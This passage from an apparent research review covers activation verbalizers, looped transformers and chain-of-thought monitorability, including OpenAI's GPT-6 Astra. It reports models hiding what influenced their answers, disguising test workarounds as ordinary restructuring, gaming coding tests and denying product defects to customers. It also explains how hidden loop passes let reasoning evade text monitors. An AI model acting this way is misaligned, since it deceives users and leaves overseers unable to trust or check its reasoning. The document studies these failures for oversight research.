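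Lek and colleagues also retrained the method on three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing defects became more common as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a substantial rate of false claims from their Claude verbalizers, but the rate stayed roughly flat during training. The two studies used different target models and different judges, so the trend may not generalize.

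Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading descriptions for their themes. In their data, claims about the general subject were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They could check this only for claims about the text. The claims an auditor most wants, about what a model is planning or suspects, cannot be checked against the text.

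Denamganaï tested how well descriptions help a reader distinguish a true account of a conversation from false ones that differ in one or two details. The score measures how much of the gap between an uninformed reader and a perfect one the description closes. A language model that read the descriptions scored 12% for a Qwen model and about 25% for a Gemma model. The same reader scored 92% to 100% when given the conversation itself. Replacing the description with an oracle's answer to one general question raised the score only to 19%, so autoencoders are not the only method with this weakness.

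Another of Denamganaï's experiments tested whether descriptions of activations reveal why a model made a decision. A prompt contained a hint to the answer of a multiple-choice question, and running the model again without the hint showed whether the hint had caused its answer. A simple probe could detect this from the activation, but the verbalizer's descriptions never mentioned the hint. Readers could recover little about the hint's effect from these descriptions or from the text of the other tools.

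### Knowledge that belongs to the verbalizer

A verbalizer is a language model with its own knowledge, so its correct descriptions may depend little on the activation. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) compared a verbalizer trained on LatentQA with an ordinary model that received only the input text, using questions about facts such as a country's currency. With a Llama model, both answered 64% of the questions correctly on average. With a Ministral model, the verbalizer answered 61% correctly and the ordinary model 68%. Success on these questions therefore doesn't show that a verbalizer got anything from the activations beyond what was in the input text.

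They then designed a task in which the verbalizer and the target model had learned different facts. The verbalizers often gave the facts they had learned instead of the target model's. If a target model wrongly associated a person with France, for example, the verbalizer might report the correct country and hide the error an auditor was looking for.

Other experiments show that verbalizers do use the activations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) combines the activations of three words in an analogy into one vector and checks whether the description names the fourth. At the most favourable position, the description did so 80% to 87% of the time. Where the third word's activation alone never produced the answer, the combined vector still did in 77% to 82% of descriptions, so the verbalizer can't have produced it just by association with that word.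 With activations taken from later positions, this held only for the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies released verbalizers, without retraining, to 12 models fine-tuned for the secret-word task. The descriptions included the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions. Together with the oracles' results on secret words, this makes it hard to argue that verbalizers only paraphrase the input. However, a reader can't tell from a single sentence whether it came from the activation, the text or the verbalizer's own knowledge.

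### Preference training and other remedies

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, September 2026) proposes preference training to reduce invented details. Its verbalizer first learns to reproduce the source text from one activation. A separate model then answers questions from that reproduction alone, so a person can see whether an error arose in the reproduction or the answer.

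For each activation, the verbalizer writes eight attempts at the source text x. Each attempt x̂ receives a score:

R = λ_g G + λ_d D + λ_a A

G measures whether another model can use x̂ to answer a question about the general meaning of x, D does the same for a question about a detail, and A is the F1 score for the names and numbers in x̂ compared with those in x. The weights λ sum to one. For example, if x contains four names and numbers and x̂ contains two, only one of them correct, precision is 1/2 and recall is 1/4, so A is 0.33. Training then makes high-scoring attempts more probable relative to low-scoring ones. Training only on the high-scoring attempts helped very little, so the contrast with low-scoring attempts was essential.

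When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model described its own activations, four rounds of preference training raised the average question score from 0.458 to 0.608. The best earlier method scored 0.492. On clinical summaries, which were not in the training data, this verbalizer invented patients' names far less often than verbalizers trained to answer questions.

The training also made outputs more repetitive. The share of outputs in which at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats rose from 0.6% to 28.4%, and from 0.3% to 55.5% with a larger Mistral model. One language model both supplied the question-based rewards and judged the main results, which may exaggerate the improvement. More fundamentally, the rewards compare the description with the input text, which an auditor usually already has. By Zhao and colleagues' measure, a perfect description would reproduce the input exactly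 and contain nothing about how the model used it.

Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction reward instead. Their Flow-NLA rewards descriptions that help remove noise from an activation, which uses information that ordinary reconstruction can ignore. On three models, it kept most of the gain in useful information and limited the growth in unsupported claims.

Dingeto's remedy is to train the target model with additional output layers that predict chosen facts from its activations, which keeps those facts easy for a probe to find. In a model with 160 million parameters, an independent probe then ranked a verbalizer's true claims above its false ones 96% of the time, up from 82%. The verbalizer still stated the chosen facts correctly only 44% to 46% of the time, but a person could use the probe to catch many of the errors. The method requires choosing the facts in advance and being able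 to train the target model further.

### Models that describe themselves

A model might describe its own activations better than another model could, because its layers already work with them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists this privileged access among the core hypotheses of interpretability research. In one experiment, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues compared two verbalizers on activations from a Llama model. The verbalizer built from the same Llama model answered 79% of questions about currencies and 84% of those about athletes' sports, while the one built from Ministral answered 0% and 20%.

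Much of that advantage may come from the format of the activations. Zhao and colleagues trained an adapter to convert one model's activations into inputs for the other. After preference training, a Qwen verbalizer with 4 billion parameters scored 0.624 on activations from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, slightly above the 0.608 that Llama scored on its own activations. At least for recovering the input text, a model has no advantage in describing itself once another model can take in its activations. These scores don't measure whether a model has an advantage in describing its own reasons.

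Concept injection tests self-description more directly. An experimenter adds a vector representing a chosen concept to a model's activations, then asks the model what it detects, already knowing the right answer. Lindsey found in 2025 that models can sometimes report the content of injected vectors, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention. The concern about "mouse" in the rhyming experiment applies here too, since the vector may make a word more likely in any answer the model gives. A convincing test must show that the model reports the concept when asked about its state, does not just insert the word elsewhere, and reports nothing when no vector is injected.

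A deceptive model could lie about its own states even if it can detect them, which is partly why Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer a separate verbalizer. They add that a model asked later about a decision can draw on the whole conversation and reach a conclusion that played no part in that decision.

Training can bring a model's explanations closer to its behaviour, as in *Introspective Coupling*, but the gains Cheah and colleagues got from training hardly carried over to new kinds of influence. Denamganaï cites another reason for caution, a theoretical result by Anwar and colleagues that training can change how often a model states a belief without changing the belief. After such training, a model may report its reasons more often only because it has learned to mention the kinds of reason that were rewarded.

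### What looped models would require

The studies described here tested verbalizers on Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral, Ministral, Apertus, Pythia and Claude models, and do not present any of them as looped. They therefore provide no direct evidence about looped models, and several parts of the method would have to change for use on such models.

An oracle's prompt gives the layer of each activation. In a looped transformer, the same layer produces a different state on every pass, so the prompt would also need to give the pass number. The choice of layer already has a large effect on accuracy. With one Qwen model, Torrielli and colleagues found that an oracle was right 6% of the time with activations from halfway through the layers and 41% of the time with activations from three-quarters of the way through. A natural language autoencoder has a similar problem because its reconstructor is a copy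 of the target model that stops at the chosen layer. For a looped model, the reconstructor would also have to stop at the chosen pass or learn to rebuild states from any pass.

The training questions would also need to change. Most current questions are about the text, which is the same on every pass, so an oracle could answer them correctly without distinguishing the second pass from the tenth. The ring task of Sesodia and colleagues is a better source of questions, because the point the model has reached changes from pass to pass and researchers know what it should be. Researchers could also transplant a state from another walk and check whether the description changes to match.

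Both kinds of verbalizer discard the length of an activation. Oracles rescale each activation to match the length of their own, and autoencoders scale every activation to length 1. In a looped model, both would therefore have the blind spot that Sharma and Vu found in normalised readouts. Supplying the length as a separate number would be a simple fix.

The compute needed to generate descriptions would limit how much of a looped model's processing researchers could read. An autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. Describing all 32 passes of Huginn at a single layer would take about 16,000 tokens for every token of text. Researchers could concentrate on the early passes, since the states of most looped models that Blayney and colleagues studied soon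 settle. Checking a description by editing it would also be harder than in the rhyming experiment, because in a model like Ouro an experimenter might have to add the difference vector again on every remaining pass.

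## Written reasoning in models that also reason in loops

A chain of thought is usually part of the computation it describes, because the model takes each token it writes as input for the next one. This distinguishes it from a verbalizer's description, which plays no part in the computation.

An ordinary transformer has to write out its reasoning on hard problems, because each token goes through a fixed number of layers and a result from the last layer can get back to the first only as a written token. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) gives this limit as one reason people can monitor such models. The other reason is that models struggle to leave information out of their reasoning even when told to.

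Looping lets a model carry out more steps in sequence for each token, so it needs to write fewer intermediate results. Suppose a model can carry out 50 steps per token and a problem takes 200. The model needs four runs through its layers, so it has to write at least three intermediate results before the answer. If looping raises the limit to 100 steps per token, one intermediate result is enough, and a problem of 80 steps no longer needs any.

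Even when a model has to write, this argument shows only that some of its tokens carry information forward. The words may still misdescribe the reasoning or leave out part of it, and researchers had found such omissions before looping became a concern. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, summarise the early experiments. Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers with and without biased prompts or hints, and found that these could change an answer without being mentioned in the reasoning. To test whether answers depended on the written reasoning, Lanham and colleagues (2023) edited it, for example by cutting it short or inserting mistakes, and measured whether the answer changed.

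### One written token for several hidden steps

Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, designed a looped transformer that can write down every step of a computation or only every Lth step. It simulates a simple machine with several queues of symbols. At each step m, the machine takes the symbol at the front of every queue, adds a new symbol σ(m) to the back of each, and moves to a new state q(m).

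The transformer's shared block performs one machine step per pass and runs L times before the next token, so the token at position i contains

(q(Li), σ(Li))

With L = 1, the tokens record every step, but with L = 4 they record only steps 4, 8, 12 and 16, and the steps in between exist only in the hidden states.

| Over 16 machine steps | L = 1 | L = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Written tokens | 16 | 4 |
| Hidden steps that the text omits | 0 | 12 |
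| Runs of the shared block | 16 | 16 |

The amount of computation is the same in both columns. Zhou and Lu describe written and hidden reasoning as the same computation done in two different places, with the loop count determining how much of one is equivalent to a given amount of the other.

A running total shows the effect on a reader. Adding 3, 5, 2, 6, 1, 4, 7 and 2 in order gives totals of 3, 8, 10, 16, 17, 21, 28 and 30. A model with L = 1 writes all eight, while one with L = 4 writes only 16 and 30. Both numbers are true results of the computation, so the shorter text is faithful in what it includes. But a reader who doubts the 30 has to redo four additions to check it, and can't tell from the text where an error occurred.

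The hidden steps also affect later steps directly, because each pass stores its results and the same pass at later positions can attend to them. When L = 1, every symbol that a later step retrieves has also appeared in the text, but when L = 4, three quarters of the retrieved symbols never appear there.

This proof shows what a looped transformer can do with suitable parameters. The model's tokens are machine symbols, not English, and the proof assumes that the right values are already in storage when the computation starts. It doesn't show that training would produce such a model. Zhou and Lu conjecture that a high loop count would make the computation hard to learn, because ordinary training on text corrects only the written steps. Such training also wouldn't push the model to space its written steps evenly, so the model might leave out the one an auditor needed.

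### The same model with more loops

The research version of Inkling 2 Mini allows a cleaner test than comparing different models, because only the number of passes changes. Thinking Machines Lab found that going from one pass to three raised the length of task the model could handle without writing out its reasoning from 16 to 37 seconds. If this version has the same layers as Inkling 2 Mini, three passes double its depth from 24 layers to 48, so the task length grew slightly faster than the depth.

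The model's chain of thought got shorter with more loops but stayed legible. In tests of whether the model would sabotage a task while working as an agent, sabotage did not trend upward as loops were added.

These results are more reassuring about whether people can read the text than about whether it is complete. Zhou and Lu's construction would produce shorter but legible text with a higher loop count, though the model may also simply have made fewer false starts. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could look for the missing intermediate results in the hidden states and check whether altering them changes the answer. The sabotage tests don't settle the matter because they measure behaviour. However, most tasks of concern to a monitor take a person far longer than 37 seconds, so the model presumably still has to write out its reasoning for those.

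### GPT-6 Astra's depth

On 1 September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had built recurrent depth into GPT-6 Astra, citing an anonymous source familiar with the model's development. Hashim describes the alarm that followed. Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, thought that if the report was correct, the change might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Some researchers objected to the precedent more than to the amount of looping, because they think no company should give up any monitorability for better performance.

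Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to report changes of this kind. That paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, also recommended that developers consider how their design decisions affect monitoring.

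Pachocki's figure is a relevant defence. GPT-4, released in 2023, could not work through long problems in a single pass through its layers, and a model at most twice as deep also has to write out some of its reasoning. But the results from Inkling's research version suggest that doubling the depth matters. Depth also limits only how many steps a model can take in sequence, and a better-trained model may do more in each step.

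Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes measuring how much sequential computation a system can do without passing through readable text. A developer can work this out from the design before training begins. Redwood Research recommends the measure to complement, not replace, tests of what a model can do without writing.

One such test was much less reassuring about Astra. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave the model competition mathematics problems to solve without written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the length of problem that each model solves half the time as 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warns that the estimate for Astra may be too high if some of the problems were in its training data. If the estimate is roughly right, Astra can solve problems more than eight times as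 long as Sol can without written reasoning, and a modest increase in depth is unlikely to fully explain the difference.

### What a monitor could learn from Astra's text

OpenAI also measured how much Astra's chain of thought revealed when the model wasn't asked to hide anything. It used the test suite from *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, 2025), in which a second model, the monitor, answers questions about what the first one did. In some tests, the monitor judges whether a planted hint influenced the answer. In others, it identifies which steps the model took on a problem with few valid solutions, or judges whether the model's output has a measurable property, such as cheating on a coding task.

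The score combines the share of real cases that the monitor detects with the share of other cases that it correctly clears. The simplest version multiplies the two, so a monitor that detects 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

With GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor, Astra's chain of thought was less informative than Sol's own at most lengths. Most of the difference arose because Astra wrote less and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. *Monitoring Monitorability* had found that longer chains of thought are usually easier to monitor. In three of the tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer texts of equal length.

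Two tests were exceptions, one on destructive actions and one on health questions that included a patient's opinion. In both, the planted information shifted Astra's answers, but Astra gave what looked like an independent reason for them in its chain of thought. Turpin and colleagues found the same failure in 2023, and writing more did not prevent it.

In a coding test with impossible tasks, Astra often described a workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, while Sol more openly described it as bypassing a constraint. OpenAI accepts that Astra's wording is more ambiguous but does not consider this proof of deliberate concealment. AISI found that Astra's reasoning is more compressed than its predecessors' and contains more phrases with no clear meaning, though people can generally follow it.

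In the test with patients' opinions, Astra's final answers mentioned the opinion more often than Sol's did, although its chain of thought revealed less. A monitor given only actions and final answers therefore did better with Astra on this test. Over all the tests, however, a monitor given everything generally did worse with Astra than with Sol.

### Explanations for the decline

Raschka offers a harmless explanation for the shorter texts in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026). According to the summary in a Chinese translation on the news site 华尔街见闻, he thinks a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs to write out less of its reasoning. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody concludes from this that Sol is harder to interpret. His explanation fits the finding that length accounted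 for most of the decline, but not the two tests in which the gap remained at equal length.

*Astra is hard to monitor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that greater capability cannot be the only cause of the decline. Astra could handle 30-minute mathematics problems without writing, whereas the essay would have predicted 5 to 9 minutes from its general ability. The essay accepts that Astra uses only a little recurrence, but lists it as a possible cause, along with training data that now describes how companies monitor their models. It also notes that the decline was largest in tests where a model's reasoning could be used against it. This pattern is suggestive, but the system card shows that the gap mostly disappeared with longer texts in some of those tests, which weakens the evidence.

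The essay quotes the OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak, who attributed the decline to "a jump in intelligence" and not to the architecture or to training pressure on the chain of thought. The system card makes the narrower claim that architectural changes do not explain why Astra has become better at controlling what it writes. It adds that this control increased along with the model's ability to work without writing. This leaves open how much recurrence contributed to that ability.

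In November, OpenAI returned to the same two properties, the ability to reason without text and control over the text, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). One factor it considers is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values being better. A model that gives every correct next token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity and some architectural changes improved reasoning without text, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the text. OpenAI calls both properties imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

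The November study therefore partly supports both sides. Architecture can matter, as the critics say, but a company that never used loops would still face the problem as its models got better at predicting text. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) compiles further evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without writing out their reasoning. These models also tend to be newer and larger, so a correlation across models can't show how much perplexity itself contributes.

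The post also discusses Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (Barlark, 2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports that GPT-6 Astra was about 6.6 standard deviations above the trend for earlier models on one benchmark, and GPT-6.2 Astra about 8 above it on another. OpenAI's own trend line includes Astra, which makes the model look less unusual. An automated summary is weak support for exact figures. Even if they are right, they show that these models can do more without text than their perplexity would predict, but not that looping is the reason. Running Astra with fewer passes, as Thinking Machines Lab did with its research version, would test the effect of looping more directly.

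### Training text to be informative

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) propose that developers can correct the decline by training. They reward a model for writing chains of thought that help predict its output. The training uses no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy or avoid a particular one.

For each prompt x, the model writes n chains of thought z₁, …, zₙ, each followed by an output. The reward for a chain z with output o is

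r = [ln p(o | x, z) − ln((1/n) Σₖ p(o | x, zₖ))] / |o|

where p is the probability the model gives the output after a given chain, and |o| is the output's length in tokens. Suppose a one-token output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 after three others. The average is 0.3, and the reward is ln(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If the output had a probability of 0.8 after all four chains, the reward would be zero, because the chain would add nothing to what the prompt already determined.

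The average of this reward estimates the mutual information between the chain and the output, given the prompt. Training focuses on the least informative three quarters of the chains. A penalty also discourages the model from changing which outputs follow a given chain, and so from inventing a private code.

The researchers first tried the method on models whose earlier training had made their chains of thought less informative. The table also includes a model without this damage, tested on a set of harmful requests.

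| Model before training | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-service model that conceals product defects | Conversations about a defective product in which it denies the defect | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| | Denials that the monitor detects | 39.5% | 93.1% |
| Coding model that games its tests | Programs that are truly correct | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| | Gamed programs that the monitor detects | 1.4% | 37.4% |
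| Undamaged model, harmful requests | Monitor's balanced accuracy in predicting whether the response is safe | 63.8% | 74.6% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the monitor's accuracy on safe responses and its accuracy on unsafe ones. Longer text does not explain the results for the coding model, because rewarding length alone produced chains of about the same length but raised detection only to 3.9%.

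The method also helped a model that had learned to write shorter chains to save computation. On a set of science questions, it recovered 56.3% of the lost monitorability, as judged by another language model, and kept 80.2% of the token savings. On competition mathematics, which was not in the training data, it recovered only 23.6% of the lost monitorability.

Part of the improvement came from changes in behaviour. Anwar and colleagues distinguish revelation, in which a model does the same thing but writes about it more openly, from replacement, in which it does something else. They swapped chains between the coding model's old and new versions and found that most of the gain in correct programs came from the new chains, which the old version could also turn into correct code. This is good for users, but it makes the detection rates harder to interpret, because training removed more than half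 of the customer-service model's denials and those that remained may have been the easier ones to detect.

### Whether informative text is faithful

Unlike a high score on a measure of agreement, a high reward means that the output depends on what the model wrote. This is because the researchers calculate the reward by changing the text itself, as in Roy and colleagues' causal test. They place different chains after the same prompt and compare the probabilities of the same output.

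The reward does not measure why the model wrote the chain of reasoning. Suppose a model looks at a photograph of a bird on a beach. In half its attempts it writes "the bill is red, so this is an oystercatcher", and in the other half it writes "the bill is short, so this is a plover". It always answers with the bird it named. The chain completely determines the answer, so the reward is ln 2, or 0.69. But the model may have considered only shore birds because of the wet sand, which neither chain mentions.

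If the model names the same bird every time, the reward is zero regardless of the text. The method therefore does little to shape the text that accompanies a model's most certain answers. In a looped model, these may include answers the model reached in its hidden passes before writing the first word.

Anwar and colleagues tested faithfulness separately by cutting chains short and measuring how much the outcome changed. The chains' influence increased in the coding and customer-service models, and a language model more often judged that these models' outputs matched their chains. On the safety benchmarks, the chains' influence did not increase, although the monitors' predictions improved. Consistency also improved there, as fewer unfinished chains contained a plan to comply with a harmful request that the model then did not carry out.

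The researchers also looked for passages that changed the probability of the final answer by more than 0.1. On ethical questions that included a cue towards one answer, the share of chains with at least one such passage rose from 24% to 32%. For the model with shortened chains, the share rose from 37.4% to as much as 41.9%. Both changes are well within the margin of error, so they are weak evidence that the text became more important to the answer.

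Fu and colleagues argue that a chain of thought can give a monitor useful evidence without faithfully explaining how the model reached its answer. They also object that an earlier method by Anwar and others, based on the same mutual information, can reward content unrelated to what a monitor is looking for. For example, a chain might reveal more about the wording of a response but nothing more about whether a hint influenced it.

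They train models specifically to describe the part that planted information plays in their reasoning. To evaluate this, they need to know how often a chain reveals a hint when the hint really caused the answer. Researchers can't observe this directly, because some of the answers that match a hint would have been the same without it. Let p₁ be how often the model gives the hinted answer with the hint, p₀ how often it does so without, and D the share of hinted answers for which a monitor detects the hint's influence from the chain. With R = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁, the detection rate C among answers that the hint caused satisfies

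(D + R − 1)/R ≤ C ≤ D/R

where C also has to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a model chooses option B 80% of the time with the hint and 40% without, and the monitor detects the hint's influence in 60% of the B answers. Then R is 0.5, and C could be anywhere from 20% to 100%.

The suite that OpenAI used for Astra takes the upper end of this range in its hint tests, so a good score may overstate how often the text discloses a real influence. The same uncertainty affects claims that training has helped. Fu and colleagues' three training methods generally raised scores based on either end. But for one model with 4 billion parameters, on logic problems with a suggested answer, the upper-end score rose by 12.45 points while the lower-end score fell by 6.22, so it is unclear from these scores whether the model's text became more or less open about what had caused its answers.
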